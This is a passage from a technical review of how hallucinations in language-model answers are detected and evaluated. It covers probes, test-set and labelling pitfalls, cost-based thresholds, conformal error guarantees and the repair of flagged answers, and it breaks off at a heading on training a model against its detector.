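*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) combines 18 signals, including how strongly each part of the reading model draws on the source. Across seven open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, the best AUROC on RAGTruth ranged only from 0.81 to 0.84, so a small model may be enough. On a collection the detector had not trained on, the AUROC fell to 0.73–0.77. One of the 18 signals is the score from Vectara's HHEM, so the results do not come from hidden states alone.

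### Do probes detect falsehood or unfamiliarity?

A probe that detected only unfamiliar subjects would miss false claims about famous people and flag true ones about obscure people. Obeso and colleagues' labels might encourage this, because they counted an entity as hallucinated if Claude could not verify it.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes mainly detect whether a model is recalling something it learned. A model that has often seen Barack Obama's name near "Chicago" may state that he was born there, although he was born in Honolulu. Its internal process is then much the same as when it recalls a true fact. When asked where an obscure person was born, the model has little to recall and produces a plausible city.

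To separate the two kinds of error, they had models complete 12,293 short factual statements. They then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the models' predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as "associated" with the subject. On Llama-3-8B, probes detected the other errors with an AUROC of 0.91–0.93, but associated ones with only 0.58–0.69. The probability of the answer was no better than chance at detecting associated errors (AUROC 0.49).

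This result follows partly from the method, which defines associated errors by their resemblance to correct recall. Associated errors were also a minority of errors even for the most popular subjects, where they made up 14% of completions and the other kind made up 34%. But if a model made fewer errors from ignorance, the kind that probes miss could make up a larger share of its remaining errors.

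M R Bhandari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* that models carry a signal of whether their answers are correct. They added "True" or "False" after each answer and trained a probe to tell whether the added word was right. Each word followed right and wrong answers equally often, so the probe could not rely on the answer's length or style alone. Probes trained only on trivia had an AUROC of 0.68–0.74 on one new dataset and 0.57–0.68 on another with questions about obscure subjects.

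This control does not rule out that the probes detect familiarity rather than truth. The main probes were small neural networks, which can combine two cues. Such a probe could learn to associate "True" with answers about familiar subjects and "False" with all others, and so beat chance without any signal of truth. A probe that succeeds on a new dataset may still be detecting familiarity. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found a familiarity signal for athletes that also worked for cities, writers and musicians.

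Negation is a better test of whether a probe detects truth or only association, because "Paris" and "France" belong together in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes on early layers, trained on plain statements, got almost every negated statement backwards, as they would if they detected only association. Probes on the middle layers, trained on the same plain statements, also worked well on negated ones, which association cannot explain. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) likewise found that published truth probes transferred to new statements much better than the wording alone would predict.

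These tests used simple statements that the researchers supplied, which are easier to judge than a model's own mistakes. There may also be no single signal for every kind of falsehood. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on each of five types of truth also worked on the others, but probes trained on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, did not work on those five. Probes most plausibly detect a mixture of familiarity and truth. A tester should therefore follow Cheang and colleagues' advice and report results separately for the two kinds of error, or at least for well-known and obscure subjects.

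### What an outside user can run

| Method | What it requires | Can an outsider use it on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | One more question | Yes |
| SelfCheckGPT, or semantic entropy by counting | Several more answers | Yes |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | Only if the provider supplies them |
| Probe on the model that wrote the answer | The model's weights | No |
| Probe on a separate open model | The answer, a trained probe and usually a GPU | Yes, though some versions also need the context |

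Access to token probabilities is often restricted, according to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, so most outside users will have to rely on the text or on a separate open model.

Someone with only a chat window can roughly estimate semantic entropy by hand. They should start a new conversation for each attempt, because the model can copy an earlier answer from the same conversation. Developers who use the model through a programming interface should avoid a temperature of 0, which makes the answers nearly identical whether or not they are right.

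Asking the same question repeatedly is a weaker test for hallucinations when the assistant searches the web. If every search finds the same false page, such as Thomas Germain's blog post about a hot-dog championship he made up, the answers can all agree and still be wrong. A second assistant may find the same page, so the user needs to open the source and look for independent evidence.

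## Testing whether a detector works

To test a detector, a tester collects answers, labels each one right or wrong, runs the detector on them and compares its output with the labels. The resulting test score can be too high if the errors in the test set are easier to spot than real ones, if the labels contain the same mistakes as the detector, or if the tester tuned the detector's threshold on the test answers. In *Mycelium*, a review of hallucination tests, Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue that a score therefore describes a detector on a particular test set, and that scores from different test sets are rarely comparable.

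### Planted errors and natural ones

Natural errors are those a model makes while doing an ordinary task. RAGTruth, whose labels trained LettuceDetect, is a collection of natural errors. HaluEval, another widely used collection, consists of planted errors, which GPT-3.5 wrote when told to give wrong answers. Belikova and Rykov also describe an intermediate kind, in which testers provoke real errors, for example by withholding the document needed to answer.

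Chen and colleagues at Amazon built TRIVIA+, a collection of naturally occurring errors in answers from three models, and ran the same detectors on it and on the question-answering parts of HaluEval and RAGTruth. The fine-tuned detector in the table is a Mistral 7B model that they trained separately on examples from each collection. The judge is a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The base rates and the last row are calculated from their published figures.

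| | HaluEval (planted) | RAGTruth (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate in the test | 50% | 18% | 35% |
| Fine-tuned detector, F1 | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| Fine-tuned detector, AUROC | 0.999 | 0.871 | 0.777 |
| Judge, F1 | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| Judge, AUROC | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.766 |
| Flagging every answer, F1 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

The fine-tuned detector was almost perfect on planted errors but much worse on natural ones. When Chen and colleagues plotted the answers by similarity, HaluEval's planted errors were separate from the right answers, while natural errors were mixed in with them. The detector probably learned to recognise how GPT-3.5 writes a wrong answer on request, which doesn't help it detect natural errors.

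The judge's F1 was also lower on RAGTruth than on HaluEval, but only because RAGTruth has a lower base rate. The judge's AUROC was slightly higher on RAGTruth. Planted errors therefore inflate the scores of detectors trained on them far more than they inflate a judge's scores. A tester using HaluEval would have chosen the fine-tuned detector by a wide margin, but the judge had a slightly higher F1 on TRIVIA+.

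Even the F1 scores on natural errors slightly overstate the fine-tuned detector's performance. Chen and colleagues chose its threshold to maximize F1 on the test answers themselves, because the base rate in their validation data was different. Someone using the detector would have to choose a threshold without knowing the right labels.

### Long contexts

The longest context is 1,557 characters in HaluEval and about 2,800 in the question-answering part of RAGTruth, both less than a page of text. TRIVIA+ has contexts of up to 94,000 characters. Every detector that Chen and colleagues compared by length had a lower F1 on contexts above 5,000 characters than on those below 1,000. The judge's F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.62, the fine-tuned detector's from 0.73 to 0.50, and that of SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers, from 0.74 to 0.51.

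Part of this drop occurs because fewer of the answers with long contexts were wrong (28%, compared with 40% of those with short contexts). If the judge had the same recall and false-alarm rate at every length, this difference alone would lower its F1 by about 0.09, which is its entire drop. The difference would explain only a similar amount of the fine-tuned detector's 0.22 drop, so long contexts do seem to make that detector worse. Chen and colleagues had removed the longest 16% of its training examples to save memory, which may have contributed.

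Some detectors cannot process long contexts. ReDeEP, which reads an open model's internal signals, ran out of memory on 14–22% of the TRIVIA+ test answers, even on a 95-gigabyte GPU. Chen and colleagues gave those answers a neutral score rather than leaving them out of the results, which would have hidden the failure.

### Labels that repeat the detector's mistakes

Human labels are expensive, so many researchers have an automated judge decide which answers are wrong. Chen and colleagues measured how this affects detectors' scores by testing the same detectors against a judge's labels and human labels. The two sets of labels matched on only 75% of the answers.

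| Detector | F1 on the judge's labels | F1 on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| The same judge with three examples added to its prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Fine-tuned detector | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The prompted detector leads the fine-tuned one by 22 points when scored against the judge's labels, but by only three when scored against human labels. When the judge mistakes a sound answer for a hallucination, a detector with nearly the same prompt usually makes the same mistake, and that mistake counts as a success in the test.

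Random labeling mistakes have the opposite effect. When Chen and colleagues flipped 15% of the human labels at random, the prompted detector's F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.61. So a tester needs to know which answers are mislabeled as well as how many.

### Labels from word overlap

An older method that needs less computing power counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of the answer to get P and by the length of the reference to get R. The score is 2PR / (P + R), and researchers often label an answer as a hallucination if it scores below 0.3.

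Suppose the reference answer for when the Bob Marley Museum opened is "1986" and the assistant replies "The museum in Kingston opened to visitors in 1986". The two share one word, so precision is 1/9, recall is 1 and the score is 0.2. The method labels this correct answer a hallucination. If the reference is "It opened in 1986", the wrong answer "It opened in 1987" scores 0.75 and passes.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) replaced word-overlap labels with those of a GPT-4o mini judge. Perplexity's AUROC on one set of Mistral 7B's answers fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That is a drop of 31%, though the paper reports 45.9% because it divides by the lower figure. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were much more stable, and perplexity's average AUROC rose slightly, from 0.715 to 0.725. Word-overlap labels can therefore make a detector look much better than it is, but they don't always do so.

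Long answers cause much of the trouble with word-overlap scores. In one experiment, researchers repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which left the facts unchanged but lowered the scores. After four repetitions, the measured AUROC on one dataset rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

The judge's labels were better than ROUGE-L's but not reliable. Three people checked 200 answers, many of them chosen because the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed. They found that 40% of the answers ROUGE-L had labelled as hallucinations were actually wrong, compared with 74% of those the judge had labelled as hallucinations. Both figures would probably be higher on a random sample.

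### Stating what counts as wrong

A capable judge can still produce bad labels if its prompt sets the wrong standard. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had people label the factuality of 900 answers from three small open models. They then had several judges label the same answers using different prompts.

One prompt told the judge to label as a hallucination anything the reference answer did not support. This standard is very strict when references are short, because a correct answer fails if it adds a true detail the reference lacks. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 labelled 144 of Mistral 7B's 147 correct answers as hallucinations. Another prompt told the judges to accept information missing from the reference unless it was false or the reference contradicted it. GPT-5.4's agreement with people (kappa) then rose from 0.02–0.31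 to 0.62–0.78, depending on which model had written the answers.

Claude Opus 4.7 barely changed, with a kappa of about 0.7 or higher under both prompts. The two models evidently interpreted the strict prompt differently, which a tester could not have predicted from their general ability. An audit set would expose the problem before it affects the whole test.

### How good are human labels?

Eighteen people labelled TRIVIA+ after two rounds of training. They marked each sentence of an answer as supported by the context, contradicted by it, not mentioned in it, or supplementary, meaning it made no relevant claim. For the first third of the data, two people labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more people labelled it, and if fewer than three of those four agreed, another two labelled it.

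Chen and colleagues then used a statistical model to identify and remove the least reliable annotators. Three people labelled each sentence in the rest of the data, and the majority vote determined its label.

An answer counted as unfaithful if even one sentence was unsupported by the context. In the paper's example, an answer about the Battle of Gettysburg gives the right dates and place but fails because it adds that there were over 50,000 casualties, a number that isn't in the context.

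Even after training, a single annotator was right only about 77% of the time. When two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest the long contexts made the task especially hard. If three annotators made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right about 87% of the time. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because an obscure detail in a long document can mislead all three.

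These errors limit the score that any detector can achieve. Suppose 35% of answers are wrong and 13% of labels are mistaken, for right and wrong answers alike. A perfect detector would have a measured F1 of about 0.82. With labels from a single annotator who is right 77% of the time, it would score only 0.70. The best detectors on TRIVIA+ score about the same, so a tester with such labels could not tell an ordinary detector from a perfect one.

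Testing span taggers is harder still, because people disagree about where an error begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov compared each annotator's markings on 154 English texts with the majority of the other annotators' markings. The average F1 was 0.65 when they counted matching characters and 0.29 when they required identical spans. A tagger's score should therefore be reported with a human score on the same texts.

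### Simple baselines

A detector should do better than a rule that ignores whether the answer is true. The simplest such rule is to flag every answer, which gets an F1 of 0.30 on RAGTruth. SelfCheckGPT got about 0.34, so it added very little.

Answer length is a stronger baseline. In *The Illusion of Progress*, wrong answers tended to be longer, even when a judge decided which answers were wrong. The table gives the average AUROC on three sets of questions for models that were first shown five example answers.

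| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Perplexity | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Length of the answer | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Average length of ten sampled answers | 0.72 | 0.71 |

For Mistral, counting the words in one answer detected hallucinations better than perplexity and nearly as well as semantic entropy, which needs ten extra answers. For Llama, semantic entropy was clearly better than length. Length can be a sign of hallucination, but a detector that relies on it will fail if a developer tells the assistant to keep its answers short.

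A question's topic can be just as informative. In TRIVIA+, 50% of the answers to questions from DROP, which require reasoning over a paragraph, were wrong, compared with 14% of those about COVID-19. Ranking answers only by the error rate of the source dataset, of which there are five, would give an AUROC of 0.66, higher than the 0.59–0.60 of the detector ReDeEP. Reporting results separately for each topic shows whether a detector can tell right from wrong answers to similar questions.

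### Sixteen detectors compared

Published detectors are hard to compare because their developers tested them on different models and data. *OpenHalDet* addresses this by running 16 detectors on the same answers for 17 datasets. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters wrote answers for all 17, and a 70-billion-parameter model wrote answers for seven.

The table gives the AUROC of seven methods on RAG answers to prompts from RAGTruth. SAPLMA, PRISM and MIND use a model's hidden states. The last column gives the time to process up to 100 answers from the smallest model on four other datasets, using one data-centre GPU.

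| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 11 s |
| SelfCheckGPT with entailment | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 441 s |
| Perplexity | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 4.5 s |
| Semantic entropy | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 444 s |
| SAPLMA | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 4.6 s |
| PRISM | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 4.8 s |
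| MIND | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 84 s |

No method or family of methods was best for every model. PRISM led on Llama 3.1 8B but was among the weakest on Qwen3 8B. On Llama 3.2 3B, methods that use only text, those that use token probabilities and those that use internal states all had an average AUROC of 0.66 across all the datasets. Scores varied widely within each family, however. On the same model, MIND reached 0.75, while another method that uses hidden states reached only 0.57.

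Stated confidence was usually a weak detector, and its performance varied widely. One model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 on trivia but only 0.51, barely better than chance, on a set of maths problems.

Slower detectors did not reliably perform better. In the timing test, perplexity and SelfCheckGPT with entailment both had an average AUROC of 0.77, although SelfCheckGPT took about 100 times as long. These averages are rough because each dataset had at most 100 examples, only some of which were used for testing.

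Three features of the comparison limit how far its results apply. GPT-4o mini supplied both the test labels and the labels used to train SAPLMA and PRISM, so those two methods could have learned its mistakes. The researchers also used the test labels to decide whether a high score meant more or less risk, so no method could have an AUROC below 0.5. On the smallest test, which had 33 answers, a detector guessing at random would average nearly 0.6 under this rule. *OpenHalDet* also includes no detectors that compare an answer with its sources, such as HHEM or MiniCheck, so its RAG results don't show whether those would do better.

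### Do the results apply to current models?

Most of these tests used answers from small or older models. HaluEval's errors come from GPT-3.5, RAGTruth's answers from 2023 models, and TRIVIA+'s from models released in 2024 or earlier. The tests by Valjakka and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 only as judges. Detectors may do better or worse on answers from current leading models, which could make different kinds of errors.

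Errors are also likely to be rarer. In TRIVIA+, the largest of the three models got 18% of its answers wrong, compared with more than 40% for the two smaller ones. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured one kind of natural error, how often five newer models mention software packages that do not exist. The share of mentioned packages that did not exist ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini.

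Testing a detector takes a larger sample when errors are rare. To include 100 wrong answers, a random sample needs about 290 answers at TRIVIA+'s rate of wrong answers, but 2,000 if the assistant is wrong 5% of the time. Even with 100 wrong answers, a measured recall of 75% has a 95% confidence interval from about 66% to 82%.

### A test protocol

A company choosing a detector for its own assistant can avoid most of these problems by following six steps:

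1. **Collect natural errors.** Take a random sample of the assistant's answers to real questions, and save the context for each. Label unflagged answers too, because flagged ones alone cannot reveal what the detector missed. If errors are rare, add harder questions but report their results separately.
2. **Label the answers by hand.** Write down whether the labels measure faithfulness or factuality. Have at least two people label each answer without seeing the detector's score, and a third settle disagreements. Report how often the first two agreed.
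3. **Set the threshold on separate answers.** Choose the threshold and any prompt wording on one part of the sample, then measure performance on the rest. Keep all answers that use the same document in the same part, as Chen and colleagues did, so that the detector cannot benefit from having seen the document before.
4. **Run simple baselines.** Compare the detector with flagging everything, answer length, topic alone and a plain judge prompt. If a baseline does as well, use the baseline or look for a better detector.
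5. **Break down the results.** Report recall, false-alarm rate and AUROC with intervals for short and long contexts and for each main topic. Include the base rate for each group. Count answers that the detector could not process.
6. **Measure the full cost.** Include extra answers, calls to a judge, training and human labelling as well as the time to calculate the score. Measure the delay on the longest contexts, because a check that is fast on a short page may be too slow on a long contract.

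## Choosing a threshold and deciding what a flag should trigger

Errors are usually rarer in a live assistant's answers than in a test set, so a detector that tests well can still produce mostly false alarms once deployed. How much that matters depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes and what happens to a flagged answer.

### From a test score to real use

The prompted judge that Chen and colleagues tested had 82% recall and 60% precision on TRIVIA+, a set of naturally occurring errors. Of every 1,000 answers, 350 were wrong, and the judge flagged about 287 of them. At 60% precision, it raised about 478 flags in total. It therefore flagged about 191 of the 650 right answers, a false-alarm rate of about 29%.

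Now suppose the same judge checks 1,000 answers from an assistant that is wrong only 5% of the time.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 41 | 279 | 320 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 671 | 680 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 13% of the flagged answers are wrong. Withholding all of them would cut the error rate among the answers users see from 5% to 1.3%, but users would lose nearly a third of all answers.

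This calculation is valid only if the judge's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same on the new answers, and they may not. A better assistant's remaining errors could be subtler, which would lower recall, and easier questions could produce fewer false alarms. The only way to find out is to label a sample of the assistant's own answers.

When errors are rare, reducing false alarms improves precision far more than catching the last few errors does. Cutting the judge's false-alarm rate from 29% to 5% would raise its precision from 13% to 46%, while perfect recall would raise it only to 15%.

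### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose a missed error costs M, a false alarm costs F, and an answer has a probability r of being wrong. Passing the answer costs rM on average, and flagging it costs (1 − r)F. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

r > F / (F + M).

If a missed error does eight times as much harm as a false alarm, the system should flag any answer with more than a 1 in 9 (11%) chance of being wrong. The threshold is calculated differently if a person reviews every flagged answer, because the review costs the same whether or not the answer is wrong. If a review costs £2 and always prevents an error costing £40, it is worth reviewing any answer with more than a 2 in 40 (5%) chance of being wrong.

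The judge in the example gives only a yes or no, so its operator cannot adjust the threshold. It raises 279 false alarms and catches 41 errors, so its flags are better than no check only if a missed error does at least seven times as much harm as a false alarm.

The formula also needs calibrated probabilities, which most detectors do not provide. A tester can instead count the mistakes at each threshold on an audit set. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) published such counts in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They prompted a language model to estimate the probability that the source supported each claim, and flagged claims whose probability was below a threshold. They compared the flags with human labels for 6,921 claims, of which 1,206 were at least partly unsupported. The table adds a weighted total of the mistakes, counting each false alarm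 as 1 and each missed error at one of three weights.

| Threshold | Missed | False alarms | Cost if a miss counts as 3 | Cost if it counts as 8 | Cost if it counts as 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 254 | 1,098 | **1,860** | 3,130 | 6,178 |
| 0.50 | 171 | 1,549 | 2,062 | **2,917** | 4,969 |
| 0.90 | 108 | 2,217 | 2,541 | 3,081 | **4,377** |

Each of the three thresholds gives the lowest weighted total of errors for one set of weights. F1 was highest at 0.10, so a developer who maximised F1 would have chosen a poor threshold for any use in which missed errors are very harmful. The table also shows why uncalibrated scores are a problem. When a miss counts as 8, the formula would flag every claim with less than an 89% probability of support, yet a threshold of 0.50 gives a lower weighted total than one of 0.90.

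If the audit set has a different base rate from real use, the tester should reweight the counts. With a real base rate of b, the average cost per answer is

b × (1 − recall) × M + (1 − b) × false-alarm rate × F.

An assistant that answers questions about both drug doses and opening hours needs a different threshold for each, because the costs differ.

### Answering only some of the questions

Many organisations find it easier to set a target error rate than to put a price on errors. In selective answering, the system answers only when the risk score is low enough. The threshold determines both the share of questions answered and the error rate among those answers. Mulakkayala and colleagues' counts show the same trade-off for claims.

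| Threshold | Share of claims kept | Unsupported share of those kept |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 17.4% |
| 0.10 | 70% | 5.2% |
| 0.50 | 63% | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 52% | 3.0% |

Removing the riskiest 30% of claims cuts the unsupported share by 12 percentage points. Removing another 18% cuts it by only about 2 more, because by then most of the removed claims are supported.

Even a perfect detector has to withhold some answers. If a share μ of all answers is wrong and the target is α, the best possible system withholds only wrong answers until the target is met. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share it must withhold as

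(μ − α) / (1 − α).

An assistant that is wrong 35% of the time would have to withhold at least 28% of its answers to reach a 10% error rate among the answers it shows. For the assistant that is wrong 5% of the time, a perfect detector could reach a 1.3% error rate by withholding about 37 answers in 1,000, while the TRIVIA+ judge would have to withhold 320. By first calculating the minimum share of answers to withhold, a team can avoid tuning a detector to meet a target that would leave too few answers to be useful.

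A detector with a high AUROC may still be unable to meet a strict error-rate target. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson et al., 2026) tested semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. On trivia answers from Qwen3 4B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.84, but many right and wrong answers had an entropy of almost zero. No threshold can separate answers with the same score. If 10% of the zero-entropy answers were wrong, for example, the error rate could not fall below 10% unless the system stopped answering.

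Phillips and colleagues found the same problem on biomedical questions with Ministral 8B. When they tuned entropy-based detectors to strict error-rate targets, the error rate on new questions stayed well above those targets. Adding a probe that predicted correctness from the model's hidden states usually helped, though not reliably for semantic entropy on the hardest medical questions. The study tested four small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. Testers should still plot the error rate against the share of questions answered, and check the part of the curve they intend to use.

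### Conformal methods and what they guarantee

A threshold that meets a target on an audit set can miss it on new questions by chance. Conformal methods choose the threshold in a way that guarantees an error rate, provided that the new questions resemble the old ones. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, used this approach to remove doubtful claims from long answers:

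1. Collect answers to a set of questions, split them into claims, and have people label each claim.
2. Score each claim by confidence, for example by counting how many of five further answers to the same question repeat it.
3. For each question, find the lowest threshold from which every remaining claim is right, including at all higher thresholds.
4. Sort these thresholds from lowest to highest. With n questions and a permitted failure rate of α, choose the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
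5. In each new answer, delete the claims that score below the chosen threshold and join the rest.

With 50 questions and a permitted failure rate of 20%, step 4 chooses the 41st threshold. If a new question comes from the same source as those 50, its own lowest safe threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions when all the thresholds are ranked from lowest to highest. The chance that it is no higher than the chosen threshold is therefore at least 41/51, or 80.4%, and in those cases every claim left in the answer is right.

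This argument holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the method then deletes more claims. In tests with GPT-4, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of biographies with no wrong claims from about 25% to 80% by deleting about half of the claims. On mathematics problems, they gained about 15 percentage points by deleting only about 10% of the claims.

The guarantee is an average over questions, so it does not give any particular answer an 80% chance of being right. An assistant could succeed on 95% of the easiest three-quarters of questions and 35% of the rest, and still average 80%. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) found a gap of this kind on questions about inventions and landmarks. The older method, which used one threshold for all of these questions, met its target overall but not within each topic, while a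 version that adapted to the question came close in both topics.

Selective answering has the same weakness. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out that a single threshold can keep the average error rate at 10% while the rate on hard questions is far higher. Setting a separate threshold for each group of questions would help, but it requires enough labelled answers in every group.

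The guarantee is also an average over possible audit sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. Some methods for selective answering add a margin to allow for this. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the error rate among accepted answers, then picks the loosest threshold at which that limit meets the target. Kotte's simplest margin is √(ln(2/δ)/2n), where n is the number of accepted answers and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With 500 accepted answers and δ = 10%, the margin is 5.5 percentage points, so the observed error rate must be 4.5% or less to certify a 10% target.

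Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. Kotte avoids this by starting with the strictest threshold and stopping at the first one that fails. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method that tried every threshold and kept the loosest one that met a slightly stricter version of the target on the labelled data. Because the error rate can rise or fall as a threshold loosens, that method could choose a threshold whose error rate looked low by chance, and the paper gives an exact example in which the method missed its target. The paper's remedy starts from a threshold certified as safe on separate data and loosens it only by a limited amount.

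All these guarantees fail if the new questions or answers differ enough from the labelled ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, set thresholds using claims written by GPT-4, then applied them to answers from a smaller model. The share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. That share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding a similar proportion of false claims to the audit set brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty.

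An empty answer counts as correct under the guarantee, since it contains no wrong claims. Anyone reporting a conformal result should therefore also report the share of answers that still contain something useful. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) tries to keep answers useful by sampling complete, high-confidence answers rather than deleting claims afterwards. It reports the largest gains when claims depend on each other, as the steps of a proof do.

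### What to do with a flagged answer

Abstaining is the simplest response to a flag and the easiest to analyse. It suits questions where a wrong answer could do serious harm and the user can ask elsewhere. For most other uses, withholding 279 right answers to stop 41 wrong ones would make the assistant much less useful.

Repairing a flagged answer keeps more of it than discarding it. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three kinds of repair on 916 RAGTruth answers that a detector had flagged. They split the answers into 7,926 claims and tried to repair the 3,014 estimated to be less than 50% likely to have support in the source. The first kind of repair deleted these claims, the second replaced them with text from the source where possible, and the third tried rewriting them first. A program rejected any replacement that introduced a new name, date or number, or that failed a second support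 check. Three language models then judged whether each answer still contained a hallucination.

| | Delete | Replace with source text | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 62% | 72% | 79% |
| Fall in answers judged to contain a hallucination: Qwen | 39.2 points | 31.7 points | 28.4 points |
| The same, judged by Llama | 26.1 points | 22.3 points | 20.9 points |
| The same, judged by Gemma | 4.3 points | 2.8 points | 1.5 points |

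All three judges ranked deletion first and rewriting last, but their estimates of the improvement varied widely. Qwen's estimate was 9 times Gemma's for deletion and nearly 19 times for rewriting. Neither judge's estimates are reliable, because Qwen belongs to the same family as the model that chose the claims to repair, and Gemma labelled almost every answer a hallucination both before and after repair. The ranking is therefore better supported than any of the percentages.

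Deleting a claim can remove supported information. One claim gave an unsupported arrest date and a supported prison term of up to 15 years. Deletion removed both, while rewriting kept the prison term. Replacement can also go wrong. In a restaurant description, it swapped a claim about the ambience for a complaint that the menu was too scattered, and the study counted this as kept content. Nobody measured whether readers found the repaired answers useful.

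False alarms caused much of the unnecessary editing. At the threshold of 0.50, the support check had a recall of 0.858 but a precision of only 0.401, so most of the claims it sent for repair were ones people had not marked as unsupported. The system edited 83.5% of the answers that people had labelled free of hallucinations, and the deletion version removed an average of 2.7 claims from each answer it edited. Some of these edits may have been right, because RAGTruth's annotators missed many errors. Even so, before turning on repair, a developer should measure how often it damages sound answers.

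Asking the model to correct itself has mixed results. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used a probe to find doubtful claims while Gemma 3 12B was writing. The model then chose whether to keep, retract or correct each one. The probe caught 56% of the hallucinations. Of those, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. Out of every 100 hallucinations, then, the model corrected about 12, retracted 20 and left 68 unresolved. Inserting the corrections into the answer also made the model hallucinate less in the text that followed, and this reduced hallucinations more than the corrections themselves did.

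Searching again makes sense if the context lacks the answer or may be out of date. It is less likely to help when the model has misread good evidence. In the RAGChecker tests, retrieving more text barely improved the answers. The system should therefore check the new answer too, and abstain if the second search fails.

Human review of flagged answers works only if the reviewer is accurate and has enough time. At three minutes each, the 320 flags in the example would take 16 hours, or about 23 minutes for every wrong answer among them. Single annotators on TRIVIA+ were right about 77% of the time. A reviewer with that accuracy on both right and wrong answers would catch 32 of the 41 flagged errors but reject 64 right answers. Showing the reviewer the relevant source passage should help, and so should first running a second automatic check to remove some false alarms.

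A visible warning still lets readers see the answer, but in this example 279 of 320 warnings would appear on correct answers. The warning's value depends on what readers do when they see it.

A system can also respond differently to different kinds of flags. It could replace a price that contradicts the source, search again when the source lacks the information, and send anything about drug doses to a pharmacist.

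### Monitoring after release

A team can track a detector's recall by labelling samples of both flagged and unflagged answers. Suppose it finds 13 errors in a sample of 100 of the 320 flagged answers, and 4 errors in a sample of 300 of the 680 unflagged ones. It can then estimate that there are 0.13 × 320 ≈ 42 flagged errors and (4/300) × 680 ≈ 9 missed ones, for a recall of about 82%. This estimate is imprecise because it relies on only four unflagged errors. Across the 95% interval for the unflagged error rate alone, recall ranges from about 64% to 92%. The team should therefore combine several rounds of labels if nothing important has changed between them.

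The share of answers flagged is a poor substitute for labels. If the assistant's error rate doubled from 5% to 10%, the TRIVIA+ judge would flag 34.6% of answers instead of 32.0%. In a sample of 1,000 answers, that difference could easily be due to chance. A sudden large change is still worth investigating, since it may mean the detector has stopped working or users are asking different questions.

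The team should check whether the threshold still suits current use after any change to the model, its instructions, the search system or the detector, and after any large update to the documents. To do this, they should label a fresh random sample of answers and rerun the detector on it.

A threshold can fail badly when the data changes. In Kotte's experiments, when a threshold set on one dataset was used on another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each answer helped when conditions changed gradually, but it did not fix this problem. The paper's adjustment rule appears to make the system answer more readily after errors, so the result is weak evidence against adaptive thresholds in general.

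A monitor that also received labels for withheld answers did better. It certified none of the 16 cases, but still let through 65–97% of answers where the target was achievable. Labels for only the answers a system gives cannot show whether it is withholding good ones, so auditors should label some withheld answers as well as some that users saw.

### Training a model against its detector

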